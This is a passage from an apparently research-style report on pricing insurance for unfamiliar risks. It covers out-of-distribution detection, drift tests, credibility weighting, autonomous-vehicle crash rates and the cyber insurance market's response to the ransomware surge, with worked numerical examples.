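An ensemble of neural networks sorted the harder cases from the easier ones. The median correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65, but the intervals were too narrow and contained the true value only 60% of the time. This suggests that an insurer could use disagreement among the networks to rank submissions for review, but should not treat it as a margin of error.

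The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, produced no finite interval for 85% of cases under the hardest shifts, and for 98% of cases on the five datasets where the test cases lay entirely outside the training range. Giving no finite interval is usually the right response, but the few finite intervals it produced were not always reliable. It produced them for about 3% of cases in the concrete dataset, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

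The method also refused many cases under milder shifts when the weights were concentrated on a few past observations. Lawal and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 990 past policies have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, the effective sample size of the 1,000 policies is only about 39. The method refused slightly more often with exact weights than with estimated ones. An insurer with few past customers like the new ones would therefore have to refer many submissions, however well it estimated the density ratio.

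Repeated records can also make intervals too narrow. When the researchers split each jet engine's records between training and calibration, the intervals' success rates on new engines fell by 2 to 6 points. An insurer with several years of policies from each customer should keep each customer's records on one side of the split.

### How many referrals are real

Suppose 200 of 10,000 submissions are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest refers 180 unfamiliar submissions and 490 ordinary ones. Only 27% of the 670 referrals are real, and the detector misses 20 unfamiliar submissions altogether. If c is the catch rate, f the false-flag rate and π the share of submissions that are unfamiliar, the share of referrals that are real is

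cπ / [cπ + f(1 − π)].

| Unfamiliar submissions in 10,000 | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Referrals | Unfamiliar referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 5% | 670 | 180 (27%) |
| 200 | 90% | 1% | 278 | 180 (65%) |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 517 | 18 (3%) |
| 200 | 95% | 50.3% | 5,119 | 190 (4%) |

The last row uses the average result for CCD, the best detector in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. At that rate an insurer would send half its submissions to underwriters, which would defeat the purpose of automatic pricing. The 5% detector is still useful, because a submission it refers is 13 times as likely to be unfamiliar as the average one.

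The underwriter's next step matters a great deal, because 490 of the 670 referrals are ordinary risks that the model may well have priced correctly.

### Tests on a whole portfolio

Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, names two main properties that a pricing model should have. The first is calibration, which means that the premiums at each price level cover the claims at that level. The second is discrimination, the ability to tell high risks from low ones. Brauer and colleagues built tests for both to help an insurer decide each year whether to keep a model, rescale its prices or refit it.

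The Gini score measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks policies by their claims. The insurer sorts policies from the highest predicted claims to the lowest and plots the share of actual claims that comes from the top 10% of policies, the top 20% and so on. A random order gives a diagonal line, while sorting by actual claims gives the best possible curve. The Gini score is A/B, where A is the area between the model's curve and the diagonal, and B is the area between the best curve and the diagonal. Only the order affects the score, so doubling every price would leave it unchanged.

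To find out how much the score varies by chance, the insurer repeatedly resamples policies held back from the old period. If the resampled scores have mean Ḡ and standard deviation σ, the test statistic for the new period is

z = (G_new − Ḡ) / σ.

A large negative z means the model ranks customers worse than it used to. The researchers proved that the score is approximately normal in large samples, so the insurer can convert z into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large.

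The calibration tests use the deviance S, which measures how badly predictions fit the claims. The insurer fits two corrections to the new data. One, μ̂_bc, adjusts the whole price scale with just two parameters. The other, μ̂_rc, can move each price level separately as long as the order of prices stays the same. Miscalibration then splits into two parts:

global = S(μ̂) − S(μ̂_bc)

local = S(μ̂_bc) − S(μ̂_rc).

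The insurer simulates claims as if the model were right and counts how often each part is at least as large as the observed value. If only the global test fails, the insurer can keep the model and rescale its prices. A failed ranking or local test suggests that the model needs refitting.

Brauer and colleagues tried this on a French motor liability portfolio of 678,007 policies, holding back 67,801 of them. They kept the real customer data but simulated the claims from a known formula so they could check the answers. To imitate an insurer's imperfect model, they fitted a GLM that left out population density and the interaction between driver age and claims record. They then raised the claim frequency of drivers over 30, with larger increases for older drivers, without updating the model.

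| Rise in claim frequency for a 60-year-old | Gini score of the old model | p-value of the ranking test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.624 |
| 15% | 0.268 | 0.198 |
| 25% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| 40% | 0.255 | 0.016 |

In a separate trial, the researchers raised every driver's claim frequency by 10%. The global test detected the change (p < 0.001), but the ranking test (p = 0.72) and the local test (p = 0.29) did not. Together, the results correctly indicated a problem that rescaling would solve.

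The usual 5% threshold would have missed the 15% rise. In 1,000 simulations of each scenario, it missed drift too often, and the researchers suggest that 32% or more may suit insurers better. A 32% threshold would give a false alarm about one year in three.

Drift is harder to detect in small portfolios. The standard deviation of the Gini score was about 0.012 with 67,801 policies, 0.031 with 10,000 and 0.14 with 500. The most severe drift lowered the score by about 0.034. For a commercial insurer with 500 policies in a class, that would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is far too small to notice.

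Real claims are also messier than simulated ones. In *Model Validation and Monitoring in Personal Lines Pricing Working Party*, Berry, Hemming and colleagues (2009) tracked the Gini score of a British car insurance model each quarter. The score dipped every autumn, and these seasonal swings hid the model's gradual decline until the last quarter of 2008. They concluded that the score was unsuitable for monitoring claims models and used a measure based on deviance instead. Comparing whole years, as in the French example, should remove much of the seasonal effect. Record-keeping can also cause false alarms. Brauer and colleagues lowered the Gini score by 0.012, or one standard deviation, just by splitting policies into shorter periods.

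None of this covers a single unfamiliar risk. Brauer and colleagues deliberately set covariate shift aside and assume that the insurer trained its model on a "sufficiently rich dataset". They also advise insurers to test on new data whose mix of customers is similar to that of the old data. The first coastal house in an inland portfolio violates both conditions, and the claims on one house would barely change any of the statistics.

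### Waiting for claims

In the yearly cycle that Brauer and colleagues describe, an insurer setting 2026 prices in 2025 has claims data only up to 2024. The total loss on a policy is known only when the contract ends, as Wüthrich points out, and liability claims can take years longer. Burning Cost puts the wait for usable claims data on a newly bought motor portfolio at 12 to 18 months. Berry and colleagues suggest grouping policies by start date instead of accident date, which gives an earlier warning after a change in cover or marketing but still requires some claims.

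In the meantime, companies watch proxies such as the mix of customers. A common one in financial services is the population stability index, which compares the share of customers in each group before and after:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Companies typically treat a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). If coastal houses grew from 1% of a home insurer's new business to 5%, the index would be only 0.066, so the test would not flag a fivefold increase in the share of houses that the model prices worst.

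A more basic limit of proxies is that they can miss a change in the link between features and claims. Using a dataset of 590,540 online payments, Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first month, then used three proxies to track its scores, inputs and uncertainty over five later periods. When Solozobov added noise to three inputs, the proxies detected the change in every period. In another trial, Solozobov left the inputs alone but relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. Every proxy reading was the same as it was without the relabelling.

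That result was inevitable, because the proxies depend only on the inputs and the model's output, and neither had changed. Similarly, if phones make young drivers more dangerous, their ages and cars will look the same on an insurance form, so monitoring the form won't reveal the added risk. Early claims might reveal it, but they are not always typical of later ones. Solozobov lists early outcomes and disagreement between models as partial remedies but doesn't test them.

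Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. An insurer that ran 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level on a stable model would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. With daily tests, a false alarm within the year is almost certain, as Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working*. Farran's alternative works like a series of bets that the pattern of the model's errors has changed. If it hasn't, the chance that the bettor's money ever grows to 20 times the initial stake is at most 5%, so an alarm set at that level can run indefinitely. The method was much slower to detect changes that affected only some kinds of case, and it also can't detect a change until outcomes are known.

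### Unusual risks and wrong prices

A detector measures how rare a submission's features are, not how far the model's estimate is from the true expected claims, so a rare risk can still be priced correctly. For example, if the effects of specialty and territory multiply, as the plan assumes, it prices the first obstetric nurse in a territory correctly even though no one like her appears in the data.

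The engineering benchmark shows that a test can flag unfamiliar cases without indicating how large the errors will be. For a power station on days hotter than any in the training data, the models' typical error was 1.4 times its usual size. For yachts at speeds above the training range, it was 70 times its usual size. A range check would have flagged every case in both sets. Someone who knew that water resistance climbs steeply at high speed would have known which predictions to distrust, and an underwriter may have similar knowledge about a class of business.

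Distances also reflect features that have no bearing on claims. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by including a distance based only on the differences that separate known categories. But such a distance can't detect a new category that differs in some other way, so they kept the ordinary distances as well.

A submission can also look ordinary and still be mispriced. Lawal and colleagues trained models on readings from before December to correct a low-cost air-quality sensor, then tested them on the following winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range on any one feature. Yet from December to March, one method's 95% intervals contained the true pollution level only 69% to 74% of the time. The season and the sensor's age had changed how the sensor's signals related to pollution, and neither was an input to the model.

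Insurers face the same problem when they have never collected the variable that matters. Unless the form includes a question about drivers, even a better algorithm will give the courier with self-driving vans the same score as an otherwise identical firm with human drivers.

Portfolio tests may also fail to find the cause. Berry and colleagues describe a market in which every insurer but one starts using a new rating factor that is unrelated to the existing ones. Suppose the factor splits van fleets into two equal groups with expected claims of $800 and $1,200 per van. The insurer without it allows $1,000 per van for both groups, so the lower-risk fleets leave for competitors that charge them less. Its average claims rise to $1,200 per van, but its estimates of the effects of territory and vehicle weight are still right. This would look like a global shift in Brauer and colleagues' tests,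 and the recommended response would be to raise all prices by 20%. That would cover the claims of the fleets that stayed, but the insurer still could not offer the lower-risk fleets a fair price until it added the missing question to its form.

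## Model studies of pricing with little or no claims history

An insurer could improve the model instead of asking an underwriter to override the price of an unfamiliar risk. Actuaries already do this for firms with short claims records by basing most of the estimate on similar firms, and they can widen its margin of error to reflect what they don't know. Unlike an override, which depends on one person's judgement, a formula applies the same rule to every submission.

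The studies below measure how well models predict claims or crashes. None had underwriters price the same risks, so they can't show whether a better model does better than an underwriter's override.

### Credibility

Credibility follows the same formula for a firm's claims record as for a make of aircraft:

Z = n / (n + k),

where n is the number of years on record and k is a constant. The estimated claim frequency is Z times the firm's own frequency plus (1 − Z) times the class average. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, defines k as the ratio of two variances: how much a firm's claims vary by chance, divided by how much firms in the class really differ. If claims are mostly luck, k is large and a firm's own record counts for little.

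Suppose firms in a class average 0.05 claims a year and k is 10 years. A firm with two claim-free years has a credibility of 2/12, or about 0.17, so its expected claims fall by about 17%, to about 0.042 a year. An underwriter who gave a 25% credit for the clean record alone would be overreacting. A single firm would need 90 years of claims history to reach a credibility of 0.9.

The actuary Hans Bühlmann derived the formula in 1967 as the linear estimate with the smallest mean squared error (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025, *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*). If k is right and the firm is a typical member of its class, no other fixed weighting of the two averages is more accurate in the long run.

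### A missing record and a clean one

A firm with no record has a credibility of zero, so its estimate should stay at 0.05. If the pricing system treats the missing record as two years without claims, it lowers the estimate to 0.042 and gives the firm an unearned discount of about 17%. If it treats the missing record as five years without claims, the discount is 33%.

If claims arrive at random (a Poisson distribution) and firms' true frequencies follow a gamma distribution, the insurer can also calculate a standard deviation for each firm's true frequency, which shows how much it knows about the firm:

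| Firm's record | Credibility | Estimated claims a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| Two years, no claims | 0.17 | 0.042 | 0.059 |
| Two years, one claim | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Forty years, two claims | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

The new firm and the forty-year-old firm have the same estimate, but the new firm's standard deviation is more than twice as large. An insurer could use the standard deviation to decide which submissions to refer.

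Credibility doesn't help if new firms claim more often than the rest of their class. If they average 0.07 claims a year, the class average is 29% too low for them, and treating the missing history as two claim-free years makes the estimate 40% too low. An insurer can often fix this without an underwriter's judgement. It has probably insured other firms in their first years of business, so it can use their claims to calculate a separate average for new firms. This would work for a new haulage firm with ordinary lorries, but not for the first courier with self-driving vans, because the insurer would have no earlier examples.

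### Self-driving cars in new cities

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studies what to charge when a driverless taxi service enters a new city or changes its software. The data cover 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis in four American cities between June 2025 and April 2026, as reported to the federal road safety regulator. Waymo doesn't publish matching mileage, so Jang estimated about 116 million miles from the company's announced totals and divided them among the cities by their shares of all miles to date. This division understates recent mileage, and so overstates the crash rate, wherever the service has grown faster than average.

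Ordinary credibility weights give the following results. The average for all four cities is 5.59 crashes per million miles.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Credibility | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

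These weights imply a k of about 56 million miles, but that estimate rests on only four cities. Jang also derives a formula that treats the crashes in each city as purely random around a constant rate. With the main model's estimate of the spread between cities, that formula would give Austin a credibility of about 0.91 instead of 0.12, so Austin's estimate would be much closer to its own record.

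The main model predicts the logarithm of the crash rate by adding effects for the city, the software version, the combination of the two, and features such as weather and the share of junctions with traffic lights. To extend it to new cities, Jang trained a neural network to measure how similar cities are. The network used data on roads, population and fatal crashes, and learned to place areas close together if human drivers crashed at similar rates there. Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87, where 1 means identical.

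When the estimate draws on only one existing city, the new city's effect has a mean of sα and a standard deviation of σ√(1 − s²), where α is the existing city's effect, s is the similarity between the two cities and σ is the standard deviation of city effects. A similarity of 0.87 therefore cuts the standard deviation of Boston's effect by about half, and a similarity of zero leaves it at σ.

The fitted city effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, and even the largest raises the crash rate by only 9%, so they add little to the estimates for new cities. Those estimates differ mainly because of the road, weather and time-of-day features. The model has six coefficients for these features, estimated from four cities, and none is clearly different from zero.

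Jang gives estimates for hypothetical launches in Miami, Boston and Denver, but doesn't compare them with actual results. The regulator's file included some crashes in Miami, but there was no reliable mileage to go with them.

| New city | Median estimate, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

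All three medians are far below the lowest rate in any existing city, 2.90 in Phoenix, probably because the paper's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, that effect multiplies the crash rate by about six. Including it would raise the medians to about 4.2, 7.2 and 6.0, in line with the existing cities. An underwriter who didn't know the formula could still suspect a problem by comparing Boston's 1.18 with San Francisco's 6.98.

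The wide intervals don't fully protect against the error. Denver's most similar city is Austin, and if Denver turned out to have Austin's crash rate, the true figure would be more than twice the top of Denver's interval. Miami's interval is wide enough to include the crash rates of all four existing cities, but its top is about 250 times its bottom. An interval that wide would justify a referral but wouldn't help the underwriter choose a price.

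Jang tested the method on the existing cities by hiding each in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Jang scored the forecasts by log-likelihood, which measures how probable the actual number of crashes was under the forecast. Scores closer to zero are better. A model that assumed one crash rate for every city scored −133.2, and one that let cities differ without using the similarity measure scored −28.2. The version with the learned similarity measure scored −30.2, so the measure didn't help. In simulations where the measure was correct by design, it needed about twelve cities to reliably beat a simpler measure of distance.

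Most of the improvement over the single rate came from Phoenix. The other three cities together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. From that rate, the single-rate model predicted about 345 crashes in Phoenix, with a narrow margin of error. There were 134, so the model scored very badly. The other models allowed for Phoenix being different. This is good evidence for widening the uncertainty about a new city, but the scores don't show whether the central estimates were any closer.

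The study is even less informative about new software, since nearly all the crashes involved one version. The fitted standard deviation of the version effects is about 1.0 on the log scale, so a new version could plausibly have a crash rate anywhere from a seventh to seven times the typical one. The study also measures crashes rather than liability claims, and some of those crashes were not the car's fault. An earlier study that Jang cites found only about 0.43 liability claims per million miles.

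### Tests on unseen categories and small samples

Padayachy and colleagues tested a neural network on regions absent from its training data. To price a policy, the network retrieves similar past policies and their claims and uses them to adjust its prediction. The researchers held out the 11 smallest regions in a set of French motor policies, which gave them 76,226 policies for the test. They also relabelled six of the remaining regions as "unseen" during training so that the network could learn a sensible default for new regions.

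| Model | Prediction loss on the hidden regions (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Same claim frequency for everyone | 21.091 |
| Network without similar policies | 20.282 |
| Network with similar policies | 20.259 |

About 97% of the improvement came from the basic network, which still had each driver's age, vehicle and claims-based rating. Retrieving similar policies added the other 3%. Chance could explain some of that 0.023 gain, because the standard deviation between training runs of similar networks was 0.009 to 0.022 in the main experiment.

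Claim frequencies in the hidden regions ranged from about 5% to 9% a year, much like those in the training data. The test suggests that a model can work in a new region if drivers there have accidents for the usual reasons, but the test didn't cover new kinds of accidents.

Other studies test small samples of familiar risks. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, write each motor policyholder's details as a short text, which a language model converts into a list of numbers called an embedding. They reduce the embedding to 48 numbers and fit a GLM that uses them to predict expected claims. This method predicted claims better than an ordinary GLM, especially with few policies to learn from, probably because general text already contains information about how ages, places and vehicles relate to one another. But how well it worked depended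 on the wording of the text.

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data for reuse across many tasks. TabPFN is a foundation model for tables, trained on millions of artificial datasets. An insurer gives it past and new policies together, and it predicts claims on the new ones without further fitting. Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026), in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?*, compared it with a GLM and boosted trees on French and Belgian motor insurance data.

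The GLM was best at predicting the number of claims in both countries. TabPFN did slightly better on the cost of each claim, where there was less data. On the Belgian policies, the typical error was 3,478 for the newer version of TabPFN and 3,479 for the GLM, and the older version did worse than both. Even for claim cost, the models had about 14,600 policies with claims to learn from in Belgium and 20,000 in France, while an insurer launching a new kind of cover has none.

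### Transfer between products

Transfer learning means reusing what a model has learned from one task in another, so an insurer could carry information from an established product to a new one. Blier-Wong, Baillargeon and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Representations in P&C Actuarial Science with Deep Neural Networks*, suggest that a car insurer launching motorcycle cover could reuse its model's numerical description of each driver, but they don't test this on motorcycle claims. Some evidence supports the general approach. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, cite work by Shi and Shi in which embeddings learned from one set of insurance data were useful in models with limited data.

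In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) proposes training a foundation model on claims from many insurers, starting with bodily injury claims. An insurer with a new portfolio might then need fewer claims of its own. The model would have to separate real differences in risk from differences in deductibles, policy limits and how quickly insurers settle. To test this approach, Blier-Wong proposes comparing the shared model, a version adapted to the insurer and a model trained only on the insurer's data, while varying the number of claims available.

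Reused models can also introduce errors. An image model trained mainly on houses may describe factories badly, and there may be too few factory claims to correct it. Blier-Wong warns that average accuracy can improve across a portfolio while errors persist for particular customers.

### Choosing the comparison group

All these methods need a way to identify similar risks. Shi (2026), in *Graph-Based Embedding for Categorical Features in Actuarial Applications*, does this explicitly with a graph, a network of points joined by lines, in which each point is a category such as a town. Although a new town has no claims, the model can place it near its neighbours and estimate its risk from theirs. Shi applied this to motor insurance and reports reliable estimates for new territories.

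The modeller has to choose which areas or vehicles to connect. Shi describes two ways to connect areas on a map, either by joining those that share a border or by joining each area to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. The same map can therefore produce different comparison groups. The choice is harder for vehicles. A new electric van could be joined to the same manufacturer's diesel vans or to other companies' electric vans, and the modeller can't use claims data to decide between them until the new van has some claims.

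Jang's similarity measure also depends on a human choice, even though a neural network calculates it. Two places count as similar if human drivers crash at similar rates in both. But a self-driving car might have trouble with roadworks or emergency vehicles that human drivers handle easily, so the measure could match the wrong cities.

The choice of group can matter more than anything the insurer later learns about the customer. Suppose courier firms with human drivers average 0.20 claims a year, driverless taxi firms average 0.04, and k is 10 years. A new courier with self-driving vans resembles both. After five years without a claim, its estimate is 0.133 if the actuary grouped it with the couriers and 0.027 if the actuary grouped it with the taxi firms. The first is still five times the second, as it was at the start. Insurers faced a similar choice when they used rates from other lines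 to price cyber cover.

If the insurer makes this judgement once for a whole class instead of for each submission, it can write down its reasons, apply them consistently and have other people check them. Padayachy and colleagues expect regulators to ask why a model used particular policies to price a customer, and an insurer that chose its comparison group deliberately would have an answer. But a bad choice misprices every customer in the class, instead of only the one affected by a bad override.

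An insurer could also hide the claims of an established class, ask underwriters and actuaries to choose a comparison group from the descriptions alone, and compare the resulting estimate with the hidden claims. Repeating this for several classes would show whether their choices give more accurate estimates than the model's own measure of similarity, though only for kinds of loss the insurer has already seen.

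## Filed rating plans and later losses in cyber and AI liability insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on a customer's computers or failures in them, including claims by people whose data hackers have stolen. The first insurers to sell it had few or no past claims to fit a rating model to, so they chose their comparison groups by judgement. Many of these choices are public because licensed insurers in the United States file their rating plans with state regulators. From about 2020, a surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, tested the insurers' prices.

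Filed rating plans and later losses are real evidence about an unfamiliar risk, but only indirect evidence about overrides. A filing gives the prices an insurer may charge, but not the adjustments its underwriters made for particular customers. Market loss ratios reflect those adjustments, but also changes in the rating plans, customers' security and the attacks.

### Setting prices without claims

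Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined 235 approved filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained how it had set its rates. Insurers mentioned outside data, guesses, competitors' prices, their underwriters' experience and rates borrowed from other kinds of insurance.

The outside data was sometimes limited. One insurer took the frequency of attacks from a 2011 computer crime survey and another industry survey, and relied partly on a 2003 business journal for the size of claims. Another wrote that it couldn't base credibility on claim counts because it hadn't had a claim in three years.

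One insurer based the trend for its cyber claims on ten years of claims from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others. It explained that the two products had similar limits (the most a policy pays) and that it expected their claims to develop similarly, but neither reason has much to do with how often hackers break into a company.

Several insurers based their rates on competitors' rates, which people in the industry described to Romanosky and colleagues as common and appropriate. This is reasonable if the competitor has claims data, but if the competitor also guessed, the insurer learns what the market charges and nothing about the risk. Underwriters' experience can be just as hard to assess. One insurer cited underwriters with more than 40 years of collective experience, a total that doesn't show how much experience each of them had.

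The researchers found 69 distinct rating plans. Nineteen charged a flat rate, although four of these distinguished between broad hazard groups. In slides about the study, Romanosky and colleagues give an example for small businesses. The insurer assumed a 0.20% chance of a computer attack each year and an average cost of $49,800, so expected claims were $99.60. It reserved 35% of the premium for profit and other loadings, so the price was $99.60 / 0.65 = $153.

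The other 50 plans started from a base rate and adjusted it for features such as revenue or assets, industry, limit and claims history. Of these, 39 also used questions about the firm's security. But only one of 34 separate questionnaires asked how much the applicant spent on security, and few asked much about its computer systems. Many asked whether the firm had a security policy without asking what was in it. The plans could therefore measure a firm's size much better than its defences, and underwriters had to judge the rest themselves.

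### One filed price, step by step

Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) reproduce part of a filed rating plan in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* and use it to price insurance for a retailer with $50 million in revenue.

| Step | Rate or factor | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, revenue of $50 million to $100 million | $5,225 | $5,225 |
| Deductible of $25,000 | 0.95 | $4,964 |
| Limit of $1 million | 1.00 | $4,964 |
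| Hazard class 2 | 1.00 | $4,964 |

A retailer with revenue just under $50 million would fall into the next lower band, where the base rate is $3,502, and would pay $3,327. Crossing the boundary raises the price by 49%, though the risk is almost the same.

The underwriter can then adjust the price by a discretionary factor, which often ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 in the filings that Woods and colleagues studied. A factor in that range would put the retailer's price between $3,723 and $6,205.

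Sometimes the customer's answers narrow the underwriter's choice. Under a Californian plan in Romanosky and colleagues' slides, the insurer asks whether the customer has a written security policy and whether it reviews the policy at least once a year. The underwriter can choose a factor of 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers are yes, 0.95 to 1.05 if one is, and 1.10 to 1.20 if neither is. If the retailer's plan had the same rule and the retailer answered yes to both, the underwriter could choose any price from $3,971 to $4,467.

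The Californian plan multiplies several factors for security and management, so modest factors can combine into a large adjustment. With four discretionary factors of 0.75 to 1.25 and no overall cap, an underwriter could charge the retailer anything from $1,571 to $12,118, a nearly eightfold range, without a formal override. The nurses' plan described earlier prevented this by capping the total adjustment at 25%.

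An underwriter can also apply a factor correctly but get the price wrong because the customer gave false answers. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) studies when insurers should audit customers who may overstate their security to get a discount. Its example is an information firm with revenue of $40 million, a premium of $3,630 and a discount of up to 25%, depending on the underwriter's judgement. The firm could save up to about $900 a year by overstating its security.

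A filing doesn't record which factor an underwriter chose, so testing the choice against later claims requires insurers' own records.

### What the prices of 26 insurers can prove

If insurers have private knowledge of a risk, their prices might reflect it. Woods and colleagues tried to infer that knowledge from 26 Californian rating plans, first filed between 2008 and 2018. They calculated what each plan would charge a hypothetical retailer for every combination of limit and deductible, which gave them 6,828 prices.

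For a loss of x, a policy with deductible D and limit L pays

- 0 if x is less than D;
- x − D if x is between D and D + L;
- L if x is greater than D + L.

The researchers assumed that each price equalled the expected payment, with nothing added for expenses or profit. They then tried different loss distributions, calculated the price each implied for every policy, and adjusted the distributions to reduce the average percentage error.

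In the plan in the table, for example, doubling the limit to $2 million multiplies the price by 1.132, which adds $655. Under the researchers' assumption, the insurer therefore expects to pay $655 a year for the second million dollars of cover. It can never pay more than $1 million for that layer, so it must believe that the chance of a loss reaching that layer is at least $655 / $1,000,000, or about 1 in 1,500.

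No single type of distribution fitted all the insurers. The gamma distribution fitted best for 16 of the 26, but its average error across all the plans was 22%. Woods and colleagues averaged the best fits. The result implied a 2.3% chance each year that the retailer would suffer a liability loss of $100,000 to $10 million.

It also implied an expected loss of $428,000 a year, which is hard to believe for a firm of this size. Over half of that figure comes from the part of one insurer's fitted curve that covers losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, at least 20 times the retailer's revenue. Only one insurer in the sample offered a limit above $50 million. Prices contain no information about losses beyond the limit, because the insurer pays the same amount however far the loss exceeds it. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their estimate is extrapolation.

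The insurers were also far from unanimous. Their base premiums for cyber liability ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, although differences in cover may explain some of that. Closer agreement would have been only slightly more reassuring, because averaging removes errors only to the extent that they are independent. If n insurers make errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

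σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If 26 insurers each make an estimate with an error of 50%, the average has an error of about 10% when they work independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 36%, and adding more insurers would barely reduce it. A correlation that high is plausible for insurers that copy each other's rates. Woods and colleagues warn of group-think among insurers with close professional ties.

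Insurers may also file prices that differ from their own view of expected claims. Woods and colleagues suggest that some may underprice cyber cover to gain claims data, or may file prices they know to be wrong and rely on underwriters to correct them. If underwriters do correct them, the discretionary factor would be a routine part of the price, and a factor of 1.00 would not mean that the underwriter agreed with the model. The researchers recommend collecting the prices insurers actually quote to find out whether this happens.

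Some filed prices fell shortly before the ransomware surge. Of three insurers that updated their rates, one cut its price sharply in 2018, another by more than 40% after nine years, and the third raised its price slightly. Fourteen of the 26 insurers offered ransomware cover, at an average base premium of $843, compared with $7,211 for cyber liability. Many insurers charged separately for business interruption, which ransomware can also cause, so the $843 was only part of the price of the risk. Still, insurers had priced ransomware as a minor addition to liability cover. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements study, reports that ransomware has since become the leading source of cyber insurance losses.

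### The ransomware surge

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, or NAIC, which represents state regulators, collects the premiums and policy counts of American insurers. Dividing one by the other, using figures from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), shows how abruptly the market changed:

| Year | Premiums | Policies | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
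| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 |

Premium per policy is a rough measure of price, because it also changes when customers buy a different mix of policies. In 2024, cyber cover added to another policy accounted for 55% of policies but only 4% of premiums. Insurers also reduced cover, so some customers were paying more for less. GAO (2021), the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that insurers cut limits for sectors such as healthcare and education, and SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insurance* describes higher deductibles and tighter terms for ransomware.

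The loss ratio rose above 50% during the surge. The American Academy of Actuaries puts it between 40% and 50% from 2022 to 2024, so the higher prices and whatever else changed restored the market's margins.

Most of the evidence suggests that insurers raised prices across the whole market. In a survey of brokers cited by GAO, more than half of their clients faced increases of 10% to 30% in late 2020. Christopher Graham, an analyst at the rating agency AM Best, told Reinsurance News that the surge raised prices immediately. Premium per policy rose by 171% between 2020 and 2022, and discretionary factors alone would be unlikely to produce a change that large. Moving a customer from the biggest credit to the biggest debit on a single factor that ranges from 0.75 to 1.25 raises the price by two thirds.

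Outsiders can't tell from the filings how much of the increase in domestic premiums from 2020 to 2022 came from new base rates and how much from underwriters, because most of it occurred at insurers without public rating plans. These surplus lines insurers, which sell outside the licensed market and are free of some of its restrictions, accounted for 79% of the increase. Their premiums rose from $0.74 billion to $4.27 billion, while those of licensed insurers rose from $2.04 billion to $2.97 billion.

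Underwriters may also have improved the loss ratio by refusing firms with poor security. In Insurance Journal's *‘It’s Not Been Fun’* (2022), one broker credits the market with forcing clients to plan for attacks to get insurance. If those plans prevented claims, part of the improvement came from lower risk rather than better estimates of the old risks.

An insurer's loss ratio can also improve without any reduction in mispricing. Suppose two firms have expected claims of $400 and $1,200, and claims should make up half of the premium. The right prices are $800 and $2,400, but the insurer charges each firm $1,000. Its expected loss ratio is 80%, and the gaps between charged and correct prices are $200 and $1,400. It then raises both prices to $1,600. The loss ratio falls to its target of 50%, but the gaps are now $800 each and still total $1,600. An underwriter who could tell the two firms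 apart would have reduced the gaps, but the loss ratio alone wouldn't show that reduction.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, takes the long record of profit in cyber insurance as a sign that aggregate pricing models are working. That is reasonable for ordinary losses, but profit is little evidence that individual prices are right, and even less that insurers have priced in rare events that hit many customers at once. Suppose ordinary attacks cost an insurer $500 per policy each year, and a failure shared by every customer, with a 1% chance of happening each year, costs $50,000 per policy. Expected claims are then $1,000 per policy each year. An insurer charging that amount has a 90% chance of going ten years without the shared failure and reporting an average loss ratio of about 50%, even though its expected loss ratio is 100%.

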